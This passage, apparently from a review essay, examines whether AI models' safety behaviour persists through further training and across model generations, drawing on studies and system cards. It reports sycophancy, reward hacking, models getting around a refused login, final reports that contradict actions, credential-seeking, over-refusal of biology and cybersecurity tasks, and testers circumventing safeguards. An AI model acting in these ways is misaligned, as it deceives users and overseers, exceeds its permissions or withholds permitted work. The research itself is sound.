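Choosing among a model's answers can also make a fault more common. Suppose 30% of its answers are sycophantic, and only the highest-scoring of every three is kept. The kept answer will be sycophantic 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) if sycophantic answers always score highest, but only 3% of the time (0.3³) if they always score lowest. In the experiments, scores usually had little relation to bad behaviour, so this couldn't explain most of the effects. Training on one unselected answer per question also reduced reward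 hacking, but it didn't increase sycophancy, which suggests that choosing or revising answers was partly responsible where sycophancy did increase.

Ordinary post-training seemed to protect models from the increase in sycophancy. Consistency training raised it by an average of 20 points in Llama base models but had almost no effect on the versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers had also made their models sycophantic on purpose, and they point out that earlier work found consistency training helpful in models that usually gave honest answers to begin with, because it reinforced that honesty.

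The results may not hold at larger sizes either. In the 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training removed emergent misalignment but made reward hacking worse, the opposite of its usual effect in smaller models. Africa and Mani ran only one seed per experiment at that size, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal, but it is enough reason for developers to test larger models directly rather than rely on results from smaller ones.

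### Can good behaviour resist harmful training?

A model that keeps its good behaviour through harmless training may still lose it when someone deliberately trains it to misbehave. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models more resistant to this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic situations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and benefit than a model that received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

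They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and, for comparison, did the same to a model from before the reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each model's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with reinforcement learning on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
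| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at giving medical advice, which is what the harmful training taught. Bad behaviour spread less to other subjects in the model trained with reinforcement learning.

This doesn't show that the beneficial traits provided the protection. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. A fair test would apply the harmful fine-tuning to a model that had equally long reinforcement learning without the 5% of special data. The researchers did use such a model in a separate test, in which they prompted the models to give poor medical guidance. That model's average score on five health tests fell by 0.25, compared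 with 0.12 for the model trained on beneficial traits. So the special data seem to help against harmful prompts, but whether they help against harmful training is unclear. The paper doesn't give the models' size.

Tice and colleagues report that alignment pretraining gave their 6.9-billion-parameter models no extra protection against emergent misalignment during narrowly harmful training, although the same kind of good behaviour had survived benign training.

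Another approach is meant to limit what a model learns from harmful examples. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that they want bad answers. The model is then less likely to misbehave when that instruction is absent. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a 120-billion-parameter model earlier, during midtraining. They taught it that AI systems may behave badly in a special context, marked by a newly invented token. They later fine-tuned the model on risky advice within that context and tested it outside that context.

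The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but no special midtraining. On broader tests, misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice even further, and prompts that resembled the harmful training could still bring back bad behaviour without the special token. The benefit did not reliably carry over to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

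## Do results carry over from one model generation to the next?

Choosing a developer because its last model was the safest is much like buying last year's best-performing fund. Neither the customer nor the investor can rerun the past with one thing changed, and the conditions that produced the good result may no longer hold. Comparisons between released model generations are therefore the closest parallel in AI to studies of fund returns.

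Comparisons between model generations are also the hardest persistence tests to carry out, because size, data and training usually all change at once, and the tests given to the models change as well. A score of 95% on a safety test may not mean the same thing from one generation to the next, because developers replace the questions, the grader or the rules about which answers count as safe.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

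In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by studying a whole population of models. They asked what benchmark score a developer can expect to reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute, and whether that score changes over time. Most of their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested thousands of open models on the same six benchmarks before it closed in March 2025.

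The highest score at each level of compute can be misleading. It tends to rise as people test more models, even if the models aren't getting better, and a single odd result can determine it. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 48% on hard maths problems. The next best version of the same model scored 36% and 8%.

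Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with that much compute exceed. They used a sigmoid like the ones that predict accuracy from loss, but with the logarithm of pretraining compute in place of loss. To fit it, they used a penalty called pinball loss. Apart from some smoothing, a model that scores y where the curve predicts q adds

- 0.98 × (y − q) if it is above the curve
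- 0.02 × (q − y) if it is below.

A model one point above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much as a model one point below it. With 100 models, the two sides balance when two models are above the curve and 98 are below, because 2 × 0.98 equals 98 × 0.02.

The researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked each fit on the period that followed. Coverage error is the share of new models at or below the old curve, minus the intended 98%. It stayed within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA (difficult science questions) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories). Too many new models beat the old curve on the maths problems, most clearly in the earliest comparison. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval,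 a test of following instructions.

An error of 2 points is a less demanding standard than it sounds. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so even a curve that is far too high has an error of only 2 points. If the curve is too low, a 2-point error means that twice as many new models as intended beat it. Zhang and colleagues also checked the pinball loss, which penalises a curve for being too high, and found it stable on the same four benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped, but not enormously.

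The later periods also contain many new versions of old models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the starting point for 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. The researchers also evaluated about 2,400 further models themselves, which provide a better test of new generations. These models were released up to March 2026 and include newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old curves still lay above these models' best scores, with exceptions mainly in maths. However, a curve that was too high would also pass this test.

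In maths, the frontier (the best attainable score at each level of compute) rose mostly for models with a lot of compute. The change is larger if we compare models by size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%, even though the frontier for a given amount of compute was fairly stable. Newer models of the same size may have had more training. So whether a capability level persists across generations can depend on whether researchers hold size or compute constant.

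### Why a stable frontier can hide changes in rank

The frontier can stay the same from one generation to the next while the developers on it change. Suppose developers A and B use the same compute. In one generation A scores 60 and B scores 50, and in the next B scores 60 and A scores 50. The best score is 60 both times, but a different developer achieves it. Similarly, Carhart found that the funds in the top tenth mostly changed from year to year.

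A developer can also rise in the ranking by spending more on compute, which moves it along the curve without shifting the curve. The frontier can also rise, as it did in maths, while every developer keeps its rank. Zhang and colleagues pooled models from many groups, including people who fine-tune other developers' models, and didn't follow individual developers from one generation to the next, so their study is good evidence about performance levels, at least on the benchmarks they used, but not about how developers rank.

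### Sycophancy in three generations of Gemini

Keough's *The Granularity Gap* (2026) is the most detailed safety comparison of model generations on a fixed test. He gave the same 350 prompts to eight Gemini models from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. Some prompts contained a false claim or faulty reasoning, some asked for approval of bad behaviour, and others demanded praise. An AI judge scored each of the 8,830 responses for sycophancy from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

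Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, released about 11 months later, scored 1.42. Over the same period, Google's models improved from 62% to 92% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. But the generation in between was markedly worse, which anyone comparing only the first and last models would have missed.

Both scores are averages over three conditions, two of which included extra instructions to check the user's claims. The instructions worked well, which makes the differences between generations look small. Without them, the average was 1.90 for generation 2.0, 2.64 for generation 2.5 and 2.01 for generation 3.0.

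The order of the models by sycophancy also changed between generations. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71 over all conditions), but in generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic (1.46 against 1.53). A size trend found within one generation may therefore not hold in the next.

But this reversal didn't occur on every kind of prompt. These are the scores for prompts that demanded praise, without extra instructions:

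| Model | Generation 2.0 | Generation 2.5 | Generation 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 2.41 | 3.88 | – |
| Flash | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |
| Pro | – | 4.15 | 3.19 (Preview) |

Here Pro was still worse than Flash in generation 3.0. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was also worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash, although their overall averages were almost identical. Flash-Lite was better than Flash in generation 2.0 and worse in generation 2.5. Only one ranking lasted and one reversed, so the table can't show whether rankings usually persist.

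The audit has several weaknesses, most of which Keough describes himself. He worked alone and studied one developer's models. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was both the judge and the model with the best score, and he can't confirm from his records that it judged every response. DeepSeek V3 rescored 582 of the responses and was more lenient than the Gemini judge. In the one batch that covered all three generations, the difference was about half a point for each generation, which is some evidence that the Gemini judge didn't favour its own.

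The human check gives little support to the judge's scores. Keough was one of the five raters, and three others were members of his family. The raters scored only 73 responses, and the correlation between their sycophancy scores and the judge's was just 0.23. Keough also didn't control for response length, and longer responses tended to score as slightly more sycophantic.

His confidence intervals are also too narrow, because he calculated them as if responses to the same prompt were independent. He estimates that they should be about 2.3 times as wide. With that correction, the increase from generation 2.0 to 2.5 without extra instructions was between 0.5 and 1.0 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference of 0.11 points between generations 2.0 and 3.0 could easily be due to chance.

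### Tests that developers repeat

Developers usually publish a system card, or model card, with each new model, describing how they tested it. Comparing scores across successive cards is often misleading. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones because policies, graders and datasets change. Some of the comparison figures also come from versions of older models that OpenAI updated after release, so they may not describe the same model as the earlier card.

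A better source is a test that the developer reruns on its older models. OpenAI did this with HealthBench, a set of medical advice tests, for three successive releases. The scores are out of 100 and are adjusted for length, because longer answers tend to earn more points.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
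| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the score rose by almost 13 points on the Professional test, by less than 2 on ordinary HealthBench, and not at all on Consensus. OpenAI thinks scores on ordinary HealthBench are approaching a ceiling set by noise, where the ranking of models would mean little.

Many of OpenAI's other safety tests favour new models because the company deliberately built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of requests, and half of those failures are on the same requests. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 50%, although they are equally safe. This is a form of the selection effect that makes the best of many methods score worse when retested, except that here the worst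 results improve.

Tests written after a model has finished training can give better evidence, because the model can't have practised on them. OpenAI wrote one such test after training Astra. In it, a model working on a task runs into a restriction, such as a refused login. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. But the published comparison covers only those two models, which is too few to tell whether the improvement is part of a lasting trend.

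Anthropic's records cover more releases. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards), the company used one AI judge to check reinforcement-learning episodes from every model from Claude Opus 4.6 onward. One check looked for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On shared tasks, this happened in 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models. The rates for more recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%.

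This is unusually good evidence of improvement across generations, because the judge and the tasks stayed the same. But Anthropic measured these rates during training, so they may differ from those in ordinary use. Part of the improvement could also be specific to these tasks if later models were trained more on them.

Results on a broader test are less steady. Anthropic puts each model through about 4,100 sessions in which another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated situations. By this measure, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Opus 5, an earlier release, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 had behaved slightly worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in Anthropic's pre-release tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the model's alignment risk to be very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

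Several times in 2026, the newest Claude model was not the best behaved. The differences were often small, though, and the judge in the latest comparison was Mythos 5, one of the models being tested.

### Why there is no transition table for AI developers

A transition table for developers' safety, like those for funds, requires scores on the same test for at least two model generations from each of several developers. The main public sources provide such scores for fewer than four developers.

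Anthropic and OpenAI repeat tests mostly on their own models. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports internal content-safety results as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, without giving the level for either model, so readers can see that the new model did better but can't compare it with competitors' models. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reuses the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, so readers can compare those two models with each other but not with Claude or Gemini.

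Developers don't all test for the same dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared companies and found that some had published detailed tests for deception while others had published none.

Independent testers could fill this gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, beginning in November 2023. According to the UK government's announcement of the results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between generations, from minutes to several hours. But the institute combines its results to show overall trends, so readers can't follow each developer's rank.

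Li and colleagues' survey of 32 open models comes closest to answering this question, because they ran the same tests on every model. Newer models from Qwen, Mistral and GLM were generally safer than older ones from the same developer, but these are only three developers, and their models also changed in size between generations. Across developers, later models were not always safer, since some released in 2025 were less safe than Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024.

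Three developers are too few to distinguish persistence from luck. A random second ranking would match the first one time in six. With four developers, an exact match would happen by chance one time in 24, or about 4%. If two neighbouring developers swapped places, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.8, but chance would produce a correlation at least that high 17% of the time. With eight developers, a correlation of about 0.64 would meet the usual 5% standard. Even then, one pair of generations might be unusual, just as one pair of years can be for funds.

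Researchers would therefore need models from about eight developers, preferably three or more generations from each. They would have to use the same questions, judge and settings for every model. If they saved the full responses, they could rescore the old models whenever a better judge became available.

### Missing models and changing tests

Even with enough developers, survivorship bias could distort the results. Suppose a company withdraws a release after a few days because it flatters users too much. An outside researcher who studies sycophancy a year later may be able to test only the releases before and after it, and could conclude that the company's record was steady. The gaps in Chatbot Arena's rankings suggest that many models could be unavailable for new tests.

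Results can also be missing when a model is first released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* reported on 9 April 2025 that Google still hadn't published one, although the company said it had tested the model before release. A study that excluded every model without a card on its release date would have excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro. If companies publish bad results more slowly than good ones, the models left in such a study will look safer than the full set.

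Developers also drop some tests. OpenAI dropped two of its tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page try to take control of a model, because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Dropping a test that no longer separates models is reasonable, but it ends the series of results that can be compared across generations. A developer can preserve the comparison by running both the old and new tests on at least one generation of models, as a statistician does to link an old price index to a new one.

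Keeping the old test forever can also make a problem look solved when it isn't. One of Anthropic's checks looks for episodes in which a model uses or searches for passwords and other credentials that it shouldn't have. On tasks that were already part of training for the earliest models, every model's rate was below 0.01%, and Mythos 5.1 had no cases. But on its full set of training tasks, including newer ones, Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.43%.

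An old test may also leak into the training data of later models. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 maths competition did better on it than their scores on another maths test predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.15, with 90 models). This is mildly reassuring about one test, but it doesn't rule out a small effect.

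Sometimes it isn't clear which model produced a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 often declined tasks that it classed as biology or cybersecurity and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On one test of long tasks, it refused about 35%. Some outside testers included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score, and one published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure.

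The choice of scoring method can affect the result more than the difference between generations does. Suppose a new model handles 65% of tasks and solves 90% of those, while an older model takes over the rest and solves 60% of them. The score is 79.5% if both models' answers count, but 58.5% if refusals count as failures. If the older model solves 70% of all the tasks when it works alone, the new system scores higher only by the first method.

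In some tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI uses the opposite rule and counts refusals as successes, to estimate the most that a model might be able to do. An online commentary, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, attributes the few large increases in Astra's scores on a group of these tests to that rule. If so, a model that refused more often than its predecessor would appear to have become more dangerous. Researchers who compare generations therefore need separate figures for the refusal rate and the score on answered questions, for both models.
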